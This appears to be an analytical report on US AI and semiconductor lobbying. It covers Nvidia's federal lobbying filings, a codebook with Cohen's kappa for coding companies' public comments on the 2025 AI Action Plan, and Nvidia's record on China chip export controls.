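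A company that files its own reports must include what it pays outside lobbying firms, so those firms' reports add detail but should not be added to the company's total. BGR Government Affairs (2026), a Washington firm, reported $120,000 from Nvidia for the same quarter, which should already be included in Nvidia's $1.46 million. Some published totals appear to ignore this. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, puts AMD's lobbying since 2003 at about $34.8 million, of which AMD's in-house team reported nearly $30 million. If the in-house reports include the outside fees, as they should, the true total is nearly $30 million. An analyst should add up the outside firms' reports only when the company files none itself.

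The third step is to search the issue descriptions for bills by both number and name. Nvidia wrote "H.R.3447" without a space for the Chip Security Act and "H.R. 6875" with one for the AI Overwatch Act, so an exact search can miss either. General words are even less reliable search terms. cainhillier found that "safety" returned filings on child protection as well as dangerous AI, and that nearly all the older filings on federal preemption were about banks. A bill can also go unnamed after Congress folds it into a larger one. Once the chip measures were part of the defence bill, a company could lobby on all of them and name only the defence bill.

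Named bills are still the best information in the filings, because they come with dates. In the first quarter of 2025 Nvidia named no pending bill. By the fourth it was naming the Chip Security Act and the defence bill. In the first quarter of 2026 it added the AI Overwatch Act and the Remote Access Security Act, which concerns Chinese companies' use of rented chips. It did not name the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking tools, a product Nvidia does not sell.

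Spending on any one of those bills can only be given as a range. Nvidia reported $1.29 million for the first quarter of 2026, so it spent between almost nothing and $1.29 million on the AI Overwatch Act. Nothing in the filing supports splitting the total equally among its five issue codes, which would give $258,000 for trade. An outside firm's report can sometimes raise the minimum for a broad subject. BGR described all its work for Nvidia as advice and advocacy on the semiconductor trade and AI, so Nvidia spent between $120,000 and $1.46 million on that subject in the fourth quarter, or 8 to 100 per cent of its total.

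Trade association spending should be counted separately from a company's own lobbying. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence in government, lists three associations to which Nvidia belongs. In 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association spent $1.82 million on federal lobbying, the Information Technology Industry Council $2.88 million and TechNet $1.97 million. Adding all of this to Nvidia's total would more than double it, and doing the same for every member would count the same dollars many times. Because Nvidia uses the tax definition of lobbying, its total may already include some of its dues.

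### Nvidia's spending rose as its Chinese share fell

Nvidia reported spending $640,000 on lobbying in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and $4.97 million in 2025. Over almost the same period, China's share of its revenue fell from 19 to 9 per cent. If Nvidia had lobbied in proportion to its current sales in China, it would have cut its spending.

Blocked revenue fits better, because the less Nvidia was allowed to sell, the more it had to gain from a change in the rules. The $4.97 million it spent on lobbying is about one dollar for every $10,000 of the $50 billion a year it hoped to sell. At that price, lobbying is worth doing even with a tiny chance of success, so the amount spent is almost no guide to how much is at stake. Nvidia would have had good reason to spend $5 million even if the true market were only a tenth of its estimate.

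The quarterly figures are more revealing than the annual ones:

| Quarter | Nvidia's reported lobbying | What was happening to its chips |
|---|---|---|
| Average quarter, 2024 | $0.16m | H20 on sale in China |
| January to March 2025 | $0.94m | H20 still on sale; AI diffusion rule pending |
| April to June 2025 | About $0.7m | H20 exports halted |
| July to September 2025 | $1.9m | Halt reversed; H20 licences from August |
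| October to December 2025 | $1.46m | Trump agrees to H200 sales |
| January to March 2026 | $1.29m | BIS reviews H200 applications; bills in Congress |
| April to June 2026 | $1.25m | H200 licences in use; bills in Congress |

The first-quarter figure for 2025 comes from Quiver Quantitative and the third-quarter figure from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The second-quarter figure is the remainder of the annual total.

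Nvidia spent more on lobbying in the first three months of 2025 than in all of 2024. This was before the government halted H20 sales to China, so lost Chinese sales cannot have caused the increase. The diffusion rule and the new administration are likelier causes. Spending then dipped in the quarter when the halt took effect and peaked in the quarter when the government reversed it, which is compatible with a campaign to win the market back. It also fell after Trump agreed to the H200 sales, though it stayed at roughly eight times the 2024 level while Congress considered new bans.

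Some of the rise came from Nvidia building a Washington office almost from nothing, having spent very little for a company of its size. It named two in-house lobbyists in early 2025 and five a year later. (Turner gives 34 lobbyists for Nvidia, up from 4 in 2022, but almost certainly counts people at outside firms.) Raw Story reported that in the same year Alphabet's spending rose 12 per cent and Microsoft's fell 2 per cent, so an industry-wide increase does not account for all of Nvidia's rise. But OpenAI, which sells no chips, increased its spending by roughly 70 per cent. The fair reading is that Nvidia's lobbying rose as its realised exposure fell, and that we cannot tell from its total spending whether it was fighting for Chinese sales or making a late arrival in Washington that would have happened anyway.

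### Checking the $10.5 million campaign

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported on 1 December that Teter had helped run a nearly $10.5 million effort to keep the industry able to sell technology to China. Teter, a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, had also helped direct its lobbying.

The 2025 filings do not add up to that figure. Nvidia's $4.97 million and the association's $1.82 million make $6.79 million, about $3.7 million short. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found the same gap and no source for it. Adding the technology industry council brings the sum to $9.67 million, which is still short, and adding TechNet as well takes it past $11.6 million, which is too high.

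A longer period comes closer. Nvidia reported $7.51 million from January 2025 to June 2026. The association spent $2.27 million up to March 2026, and if it kept to its first-quarter pace of $450,000, it had spent $2.72 million by June. The total of $10.23 million is close enough to suggest that CBS counted about eighteen months, but this is a guess, because other combinations could give a similar total.

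It is harder to establish what the money was spent on. Even if the two organisations did report nearly $10.5 million, Nvidia's share also paid for lobbying on energy and the workforce, and the association's paid for work on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The total is therefore the most they can have spent on lobbying over sales to China, and the filings don't show how much less they spent. The filings also cannot show that the association lobbied at Nvidia's direction. That claim rests on former association officials, one of whom told CBS that Teter had co-opted the group to fight stricter controls. Turner also quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the association "a very vocal advocate on loosening controls". His description is easy to check against the association's public statements, but finding out who led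 it to take that position is harder. The filings do support a smaller claim, that Nvidia and the association reported $6.79 million of federal lobbying in 2025 and spent an unknown part of it on chip exports.

### What the main companies spend

Most published lobbying totals for the technology industry come from Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* reports Issue One's annual totals for Meta and OpenAI. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group, republished Issue One's list for the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Axios.

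| Company | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | 2025 spending per $1m of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3m | $7.1m | $6.0m | $131 |
| Alphabet | $16.6m | $4.1m | $5.3m | $41 |
| Microsoft | $10.1m | $2.6m | $3.0m | $36 |
| Nvidia | $4.97m | $1.29m | $1.25m | $23 |
| Anthropic | $3.1m | $1.6m | $1.97m | About $600 |
| OpenAI | Just under $3m | $1.0m | $1.2m | About $230 |

The ratios in the last column use revenue from Nvidia's fiscal 2026, Microsoft's year to June 2025, and calendar 2025 for the other companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were private in 2025, so their ratios are based on assumed revenue of roughly $5 billion and $13 billion, respectively.

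Issue One leaves Amazon and AMD out of its annual count. Amazon spent $4.4 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, it would spend $17.6 million a year, or about $25 per million dollars of revenue. AMD has spent about $30 million since 2003, but that average of well under $2 million a year gives little indication of what it spent once chip exports became contentious.

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech company. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports a spike in lobbying spending among AI companies more broadly that quarter, as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of tighter regulation.

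Dividing lobbying spending by revenue moves the two smallest spenders, Anthropic and OpenAI, to the top of the ranking and leaves the other four in the same order. Anthropic spent about 27 times as much per dollar earned as Nvidia, the company with the most to lose from a chip ban. Company size explains part of the gap, because a Washington office costs about the same whether a company earns $5 billion or $200 billion. The gap is still hard to reconcile with the idea that lobbying effort follows revenue exposure. Anthropic sells no chips to China, yet it spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

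Lobbying spending is also a poor measure of a company's position on AI regulation when the company lobbies on many issues. Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy in the second quarter of 2026, so its place at the top of the table may owe more to social media than to AI. Spending totals also don't show which side a company took, so two companies that each spend $1 million on opposite sides of a bill have identical totals.

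### Why the published counts disagree

Axios reports that Google spent $3.57 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and Microsoft spent $2.69 million, while Issue One reports $5.3 million for Alphabet and about $3 million for Microsoft. Their figures match for Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. One likely reason for the Alphabet gap is that Alphabet files through other subsidiaries as well as Google. A trend line that switches between the two sources would show a false jump in spending.

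Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, measures lobbying on a subject rather than by a set of companies. Its *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. Filers do not divide their spending by issue, so an analyst must either count the full amount in each report that mentions AI or choose a rule for splitting it. The total is therefore better evidence that more organisations are lobbying on AI than of how much they spend on it. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) gives a smaller total for the technology industry, probably because banks, hospitals and other industries lobby on AI too.

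OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in politics, totals each client's lobbying spending across all subjects, removes the double counting of outside firms and sorts clients by industry. That makes it the best starting point for a single company. It is less useful for AI as a whole because, as cainhillier points out, its industry categories split AI lobbying among software, electronics, telecoms and venture capital.

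Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted more than 3,400 lobbyists working on AI in 2023, over twice as many as the year before. Counting lobbyists avoids the problem of dividing spending among issues, but it gives someone who raised AI once the same weight as someone who worked on nothing else. Fortune (2026) reported a count by Issue One that found 307 lobbyists in total for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026. Much of such a count can come from outside firms, as Nvidia has only five in-house lobbyists.

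### State registers

Lobbying on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act took place in the state capitals, so the records are in state disclosures rather than federal reports. New York requires lobbyists to register if they expect to earn or spend more than $5,000 a year. They report every two months, and their clients report twice a year. California collects quarterly reports. Both states' registers identify bills, so an analyst can see which companies lobbied on the RAISE Act, for example, but again not which side they took.

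State lobbying disclosures vary a great deal in quality. Shareholders who asked Nvidia to disclose more of its lobbying cited an analysis of another company's state filings, in which 25 of 48 states did not disclose amounts. ICCR, a coalition of investors, published their resolution. Trade associations do much of the lobbying in the states. TechNet claims on its website that it engaged on 808 state bills in 2025 and that its side prevailed 87 per cent of the time. Readers could not calculate that success rate from the lobbying registers in most states.

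A few states require lobbyists to report their position on each bill as well as its number. Colorado and Massachusetts both do, so their registers give a dated position for any company that lobbied on AI bills there.

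## Coding company positions from public comments

Public comments are the closest federal equivalent to the Colorado and Massachusetts registers. They usually show which side a company took, and they remain in a docket that anyone can read.

### Proposed rules and requests for information

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency generally has to publish a proposal, invite written comments and consider them before issuing a binding rule, a process called notice and comment. An agency can also issue an interim final rule and collect comments afterwards, as the Commerce Department did with the AI diffusion rule in January 2025. Anthropic supported that rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) and asked the government to strengthen it.

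An agency that has no rule to propose can publish a request for information instead. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) published one in September 2025, asking what regulatory reform would promote AI innovation and adoption. The legal duty to consider comments applies to rules, so an agency can read the replies to such a request and do nothing. Dinesh's *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper from Georgetown University, mistakenly cites this duty as evidence that companies' arguments shaped the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which grew out of a request for information and is not a regulation.

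Comments on a proposed rule are easy to compare because every company responds to the same text. When an agency requests information, companies choose their own topics. Their comments then reveal positions on more subjects, but it's hard to tell why a company didn't address a particular one.

### A procedure for coding comments

The analyst first chooses a docket on which companies with different revenue exposure have commented, then splits it into separate policy questions, each naming a measure that government could adopt or reject. "Export controls" is too broad to be one question, because a company can want tighter limits on chip exports to China and looser limits on exports to other countries.

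The next step is a codebook, a written set of rules for assigning codes:

| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Support | The company asks for the measure, or asks government to keep it as it is |
| Support with changes | The company wants the measure but names a change; the coder notes whether the change is tighter or looser |
| Oppose | The company asks government to drop the measure, or raises only objections to it |
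| Silent | The full submission contains no specific request on the question |

Under these rules, a company that praises a measure's goals but has only criticism for the measure itself counts as opposing it. A company that asks for "balance" without saying what should change counts as silent, because it has made no specific request.

Two people then code every submission separately, without seeing the exposure figures, because a coder who knows that a company sells chips to China may read an ambiguous sentence as opposition. Removing company names helps a little, but a submission that describes Claude or ChatGPT is still easy to identify.

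The analyst then measures how far the coders agree. A simple percentage is misleading, since two people who assigned codes at random would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each assign 24 codes, covering six companies on four questions, and agree on 18 of them. Their observed agreement is 0.75. To find the chance agreement, the analyst multiplies the two coders' shares for each code and adds up the results:

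| Code | First coder | Second coder | Chance that both use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 10 | 8 | 0.14 |
| Support with changes | 6 | 8 | 0.08 |
| Oppose | 4 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Silent | 4 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 0.28 |

Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.28) ÷ (1 − 0.28), or 0.65. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On one common scale, scores from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement. With so few codes, one more disagreement would lower the score by about 0.06.

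The correction matters most when nearly every company takes the same side. Suppose two coders each mark 22 of 24 companies as supporting a measure and two as opposing it, but they don't agree on any of the opponents. They still agree on 83 per cent of the companies, yet chance alone would produce 85 per cent agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero.

The coders should settle their disagreements only after the analyst has calculated kappa. For every code, they should record the sentence that justifies it, with the page and the docket's document number, so that anyone who doubts the code can check it. For example, the comment on the Action Plan from AI Alliance (2025), a coalition, has the document number 1371.

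### The 2025 AI Action Plan submissions

The White House requested ideas for the plan on 6 February 2025 and closed the request on 15 March. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published the 10,068 responses. *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information* gives the purpose as sustaining America's "AI dominance" and avoiding unnecessarily burdensome requirements. Companies were therefore writing to a government that had already said it wanted fewer rules.

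The table covers six companies on four questions. It is a worked example by one coder who knew what each company sells, so it has not passed the agreement test. The codes for OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of Google's, come from the submissions themselves. Those for Microsoft, Meta and Amazon come from passages that other writers quote or describe. Such passages can show that a company took a position but not that it was silent, so "No line" means that the passages contain no request on the question.

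| Company | Main business | Diffusion rule | Federal preemption of state AI laws | Export limits on model weights | Federal testing of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Access to its models | Support with changes (looser) | Support | Silent | Support with changes (voluntary only) |
| Anthropic | Access to its models | Support with changes (tighter) | Silent | Support | Support |
| Google | Advertising, cloud, models | Oppose | Support | No line | Support with changes (home government only) |
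| Microsoft | Software, cloud | Support with changes (looser) | No line | No line | No line |
| Meta | Advertising; gives models away | No line | Support | Oppose | No line |
| Amazon | Retail, cloud | No line | Support | No line | Support |

If the codebook ignored the direction of the changes companies asked for, OpenAI and Anthropic would get the same code on the diffusion rule. OpenAI (2025) wanted to keep the rule's three tiers of countries, move more countries into the top tier and end national caps on computing power. Anthropic (2025) wanted the US government to lower the number of chips that buyers in the middle tier could order without review, then 1,700 Nvidia H100s, worth about $40 million. It also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the US government before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.

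OpenAI described its export strategy in sales terms, defining the total market for American AI as "the entire world less the PRC and its few allies" and asking for easier access to it. For China, it suggested extending existing controls to chips used for large-scale inference (running a trained model) and for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns from scored attempts. Anthropic objected to Nvidia's H20 because it was good at generating text, which reinforcement learning requires. OpenAI's wording would probably have covered the H20 too, without naming its supplier's product. If their positions followed revenue exposure, we would expect both companies to have stayed silent on such sales. A wish to restrict Chinese competitors better explains both requests.

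The cloud companies fit the revenue explanation better. Google (2025) said it supported the rule's national security goals but only raised objections to the rule itself, mainly the burden on American cloud providers. Its request for "balanced" controls would count as silence on chip sales to China. Meyer took Microsoft's position from a blog post by its president, Brad Smith, because the company had not yet published its submission. Smith wanted more countries in the top tier, but also more money to enforce the requirement that the most advanced chips go only to data centres the government had certified as secure. Large cloud companies can meet that requirement more easily than the small Asian and Middle Eastern providers that Microsoft complained about, so the requirement would have raised rivals' costs.

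Company positions on preemption follow revenue exposure less closely. OpenAI put preemption first among its proposals, counting 781 state AI bills that year and naming California's SB 1047 as the kind of law it wanted relief from. That fits its exposure as a specialist whose whole income depends on models. But Anthropic, another specialist, did not mention preemption, while Google, Meta and Amazon asked for it even though state AI laws threaten a far smaller share of their revenue. Microsoft complained that fragmented rules divert resources from innovation to compliance, but Dinesh does not report that Microsoft asked for preemption.

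Meta's stance on model weights is even harder to explain by revenue, because a ban on releasing weights would put little of its advertising revenue at risk. Most of its submission argued for open models, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, and it claimed that export controls on them would "only serve to weaken U.S. interests". Meta's business strategy explains this stance better, because open models lower the price of a technology that Meta uses and its rivals sell. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights". OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false one, and said only that any controls on weights should strike a balance.

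OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" partnership with the Commerce Department on testing. Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, the department's model-testing body, and said developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks. The institute had already tested Anthropic's latest model, and Meyer notes that most leading developers, including OpenAI, had volunteered for government testing under Biden. A legal duty to test would therefore have added little to either company's costs, so compliance costs don't explain their disagreement. Amazon asked for federal help to "advance the science behind capability evaluations", and Google wanted only a company's home government to examine its models in depth.

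Applying the quoted-line rule also revealed two errors in published work. Dinesh says that no other leading company discussed open models, and so credits Meta with shaping the plan's support for them. But OpenAI also discussed them, and Anthropic wrote about the risks of models released on the open internet. In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) say that Amazon wanted controls on the spread of model weights, but in the passage they quote there, Amazon asks for investment in classified computing.

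### What automated coding misses

Carvão and colleagues read 45 submissions closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify all 10,068. The model discarded 485 as unserious or off-topic and attributed 16 of the rest to large technology companies, 249 to smaller ones and 9,318 to what the study calls civil society, which includes individuals and trade associations. It also gave each submission up to two of six "worldviews", such as accelerationist or safety advocate. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the type of organisation about 99 per cent of the time and on the worldview about 85 per cent.

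The 99 per cent agreement is less impressive than it looks, because about 97 per cent of the retained submissions belong to one category. If both models used the categories in those proportions, they would agree by chance about 95 per cent of the time, and kappa would be about 0.8. That is still good, but two models can make the same mistakes. The coding was also not blind, because the prompt allowed the model to use file names to identify the submitter.

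A company's worldview is also a poor substitute for its positions. In the paper's discussion, both Meta and Anthropic count as "national security hawks", although Meta opposed export controls on model weights and Anthropic requested them. The prompt assigned that label to any comment that emphasised American leadership in international competition, which the White House had practically invited everyone to do. To test whether positions follow revenue, researchers need to code each company's position on each question.

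### Open and closed developers in 2024

A separate docket covered open models a year earlier. An October 2023 executive order from President Biden required the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, requested comments in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* and received 362, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*.

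Meta's comment would count as opposition to restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024) reports Meta's warning that a "restrictive approach" could let other countries' technologies become the global norm. The Decoder's *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI* reports that Meta also argued that closed models can seem secure only because their flaws go unnoticed for longer, and that developers should decide how openly to release a model. Meta made much the same case to the Trump administration in March 2025. This consistency is some evidence against the explanation that Meta adjusts its position to whoever holds power, but it can't show whether the position comes from belief or business strategy, since neither had changed.

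The 2024 consultation and the Action Plan submissions together support a split by business model, but only at the extremes. Companies such as Meta and IBM, which release model weights and earn their money elsewhere, defended openness. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, asked for limits that would cost it little. OpenAI also sold access to closed models in March 2025 but did not ask for those limits, so business model alone does not determine a company's position.

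### How much evidence companies supply

One theory of regulatory capture is that companies know the technology best, so they can send regulators more technical material than anyone else can answer. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this advantage "information capture". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this theory on 40 federal dockets about AI at 10 agencies.

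They collected 13,698 comments, filing a freedom of information request for those that agencies had not published. They removed duplicates from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, leaving 2,664. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract every link, footnote and reference, and checked its output against 101 documents they had annotated by hand. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on F1, which penalizes both missed and false citations and has a perfect score of 1. On a sample of 153 citations, four annotators had reached an agreement score (kappa) of 0.71 on where each citation began and ended.

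The researchers then sorted each source into one of four groups: research articles, legal citations, government resources or websites. Simple rules and database searches classified most of them, and Claude Opus 5 searched the web to classify the remaining 2,714. The researchers kept its answer only when it reported high confidence, about half the time, and classified the others by hand. They checked 623 of the kept answers, and 620 were right.

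The statistical model controlled for comment length and for differences between dockets and between organisations that commented several times. At equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times, and trade associations and coalitions 1.7 times. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Businesses relied mostly on websites, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

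This undermines the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with cited research, at least through comments. Companies could still submit more citations in total, because the model compares comments of equal length. In the same model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a business comment twice as long as a university's would contain about as many citations. Businesses also submitted the most comments of any group, 709 of the 2,664.

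Citation counts also leave out much of what companies know. Anthropic told the White House that in its own tests DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, answered most questions about biological weapons. That claim adds little or nothing to a citation count, and a regulator would struggle to check it quickly. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether citations changed any rule, and many of the dockets they studied had led to no regulation. Earlier research they review found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. If businesses cite less and still have more influence, that influence must come from something else, such as expertise, persistence or private access.

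Sparse citation is also in tension with industry calls for "evidence-based" policy. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used similar language to delay regulation. The comparison is suggestive, but Tran and colleagues did not test whether the companies that ask for more evidence cite the least.

### Where comments mislead

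Vague support is the most common problem. Google supports "balanced" export controls, which could mean anything from light reform to repeal, and a coder who guessed would probably choose the meaning that suited Google's business. Coding such phrases as silence avoids guessing but loses information, so the analyst should mark them and check whether the result changes when they are coded as opposition.

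A company may leave an issue out of its comment for several reasons. Anthropic may have had no view on preemption in March 2025, or it may have preferred not to contradict an administration that had just asked how to avoid burdensome rules. Companies that submit nothing to a docket need a separate code. Dinesh followed eight companies and lists Action Plan submissions from all but Nvidia. Nvidia had the most to lose from chip controls and was lobbying on them that quarter, yet it has no position in this docket.

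Companies can also let a trade association state their position more bluntly. Google and OpenAI complained to the White House about a "patchwork" of state laws. In October 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used the phrase "activist-driven overreach". An association's comment should have its own row in the data, because members may disagree with it. Tran and colleagues found that associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies may leave the legal argument to them as well. Some coalitions are even harder to trace to particular companies. AI Progress (2025), which defended existing copyright law in the Action Plan docket, is a type of nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors.

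Companies write comments knowing that competitors, customers and journalists will read them. OpenAI marked its submission as approved for public release and free of confidential business information, and the government removed proprietary material from the responses before publishing them. A company's private statements to officials may be more specific than its public comments or may contradict them, and calls such as those Nvidia's general counsel reportedly made to the commerce secretary leave no public text to code. The best available check is to code the company's position again when a bill with fixed wording appears, because it is easy to express general support before there is a specific text to oppose.

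## Chipmakers and toolmakers on export controls

Washington has rewritten its chip export rules almost every year since 2022, so the same companies have had to respond to new wording with different amounts of revenue at stake. This lets an analyst check a company's position repeatedly, which a single docket does not. Nvidia has the longest record, although most of it is outside the dockets, in earnings calls, speeches, product designs and, since December 2026, sworn testimony.

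### Redesigning chips to fit the rules

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the A100, then its main AI chip, or the newer H100. Nvidia warned investors that this put about $400 million of sales at risk that quarter, roughly 7 per cent of its forecast revenue. The October 2022 rules then set a general limit on chips that combined high computing performance with a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia slowed the A100's connection from 600 gigabytes per second to 400, kept its computing performance the same, and sold the result to China as the A800. It made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. A slower connection makes it harder to train a model across thousands of chips, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

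In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and set limits on computing performance alone, both in total and relative to the chip's size. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about a seventh of the H100's computing performance but more and faster memory. Memory speed largely determines how quickly a chip can generate text with a trained model, so the H20 could match or beat the H100 at some of that work. In April 2025 the government extended the licence requirement to any chip with the H20's memory or connection speeds.

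The redesigns were legal and were not requests to the government, so the codebook does not apply to them. They still show that Nvidia valued the market enough to develop special products for it. They also gave Nvidia a reason to prefer narrow technical limits to a flat ban, since a limit on one measurement leaves room to improve another. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to stay under the limit, she would put export controls on it the next day.

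Nvidia was also asking Washington not to tighten export controls further. In June 2023 Colette Kress, its finance chief, told investors that a ban on AI chip sales to China would cause American industry to permanently lose opportunities there, though it would do little immediate damage because demand elsewhere was so strong. The following month Jensen Huang and the chief executives of Intel and Qualcomm made their case to senior officials in Washington. The Semiconductor Industry Association, their trade association, asked the administration to hold off on new restrictions until it had consulted industry more fully and coordinated with allies.

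### From the diffusion rule to the H200

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 threatened a different part of Nvidia's business, its sales to the many countries that were neither close allies nor adversaries. Nvidia condemned the rule the day it came out and, in the same statement, praised the first Trump administration's approach to technology. Companies had 120 days to comment on the rule (Fortune, 2025), and the Trump administration withdrew it as that period was ending.

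Nvidia was more polite about Trump's own restrictions. After the H20 halt, Huang called export control "a failure" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). A week later, on the earnings call where Nvidia announced its $4.5 billion charge, he criticised the policy again but took care not to provoke the president (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had opposed both presidents' rules, so the change of president affected its tone more than what it asked for.

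The government reversed the halt in July 2025, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay it 15 per cent of their revenue from the chips they sold to China. Nvidia accepted, although it warned investors that the arrangement could lead to lawsuits. If the H20 earned a 50 per cent gross margin, Nvidia would keep $35 of every $100 in sales to China after paying for the chips and the government's share, whereas without a licence it would earn nothing from those sales.

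When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia publicly welcomed it. The BIS rule that followed in January required independent testing in the United States and capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Nvidia had fought the GAIN AI Act, Senator Jim Banks's bill to let American buyers purchase advanced chips before any went to China. Huang said the bill would be worse for the country than the diffusion rule, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill.

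The table classifies Nvidia's positions using the codebook for public comments. The entries are one coder's interpretation, and most are based on statements to investors or the press.

| Date | What Washington did | What Nvidia did or asked for | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limited sales of the A100 and H100 | Sold slower versions | No request |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits | Had argued against tightening, then designed the H20 | Oppose |
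| January 2025 | Issued the diffusion rule | Condemned it | Oppose |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Asked for the requirement to go | Oppose |
| August 2025 | Asked for 15 per cent of Chinese sales | Accepted | No clear code |
| January 2026 | Opened case-by-case H200 licences | Welcomed the policy | Support |
| July to September 2026 | Moved export bills into the defence bill | Lobbied to remove or soften them | Oppose |
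| December 2026 | Prepared the final defence bill | Named no bill in written testimony | Silent |

### The Huawei argument

Huang's main argument is that a ban leaves the Chinese market to Huawei, which makes its own AI chips, called Ascend, and so deprives China of AI chips only briefly. He repeated the argument as Congress questioned him in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He reasons that Chinese firms that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which spends the income on better chips. Programmers there stop writing for CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use, and write for Huawei's instead. Huawei could eventually export its chips and software together, and American firms would have lost the Chinese market and created a rival.

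Nvidia did lose the Chinese market. Huang said in May 2025 that its share of AI chip sales there had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years, and by October he put it at zero. These estimates come from an interested party, but Nvidia's accounts show the same trend.

It is less clear that Huawei owes its protection to American bans. Huawei released a data-centre AI chip in 2019, three years before the first controls on Nvidia's, and the Chinese government had been financing a domestic chip industry since 2014. After Washington reversed the H20 halt, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. They later held back the H200 too. If American bans had been the main barrier, lifting them should have brought customers back, but Beijing still obstructed sales. Huang's defenders can reply that Beijing learned from the bans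 of 2022 and 2023 not to depend on American suppliers, so the easing came too late. The sequence of events does not settle this, because nobody can observe what China would have done without the bans.

Whether a ban on Nvidia helps Huawei depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or short of chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. A company that already sells everything it can make gains no sales when a competitor leaves, so while supply is the limit, a ban mostly leaves China with fewer chips. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 were three times Kessler's figure, although Huawei's output has probably grown since he testified. Once Huawei can meet Chinese demand, the argument that a ban helps it becomes much stronger, because each sale Nvidia loses could then go to Huawei.

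Huawei's output depends on chipmaking tools, so anyone who fears a strong Huawei has reason to restrict those tools. EconoTimes contrasts Huang's view with that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants the United States to withhold both powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Withholding both would answer Huang's argument, since it would keep Nvidia's chips out while slowing Huawei's efforts to replace them. Tool controls would cost Nvidia no direct sales. If Huawei were Nvidia's main concern, Nvidia would have good reason to campaign for the MATCH Act, yet its lobbying reports up to March 2026 listed the chip bills but not that one. The omission suggests that Huawei is not Nvidia's main concern but doesn't prove it, because a company that still hoped to sell in China might fear retaliation from Beijing.

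### Huang's resignation and return

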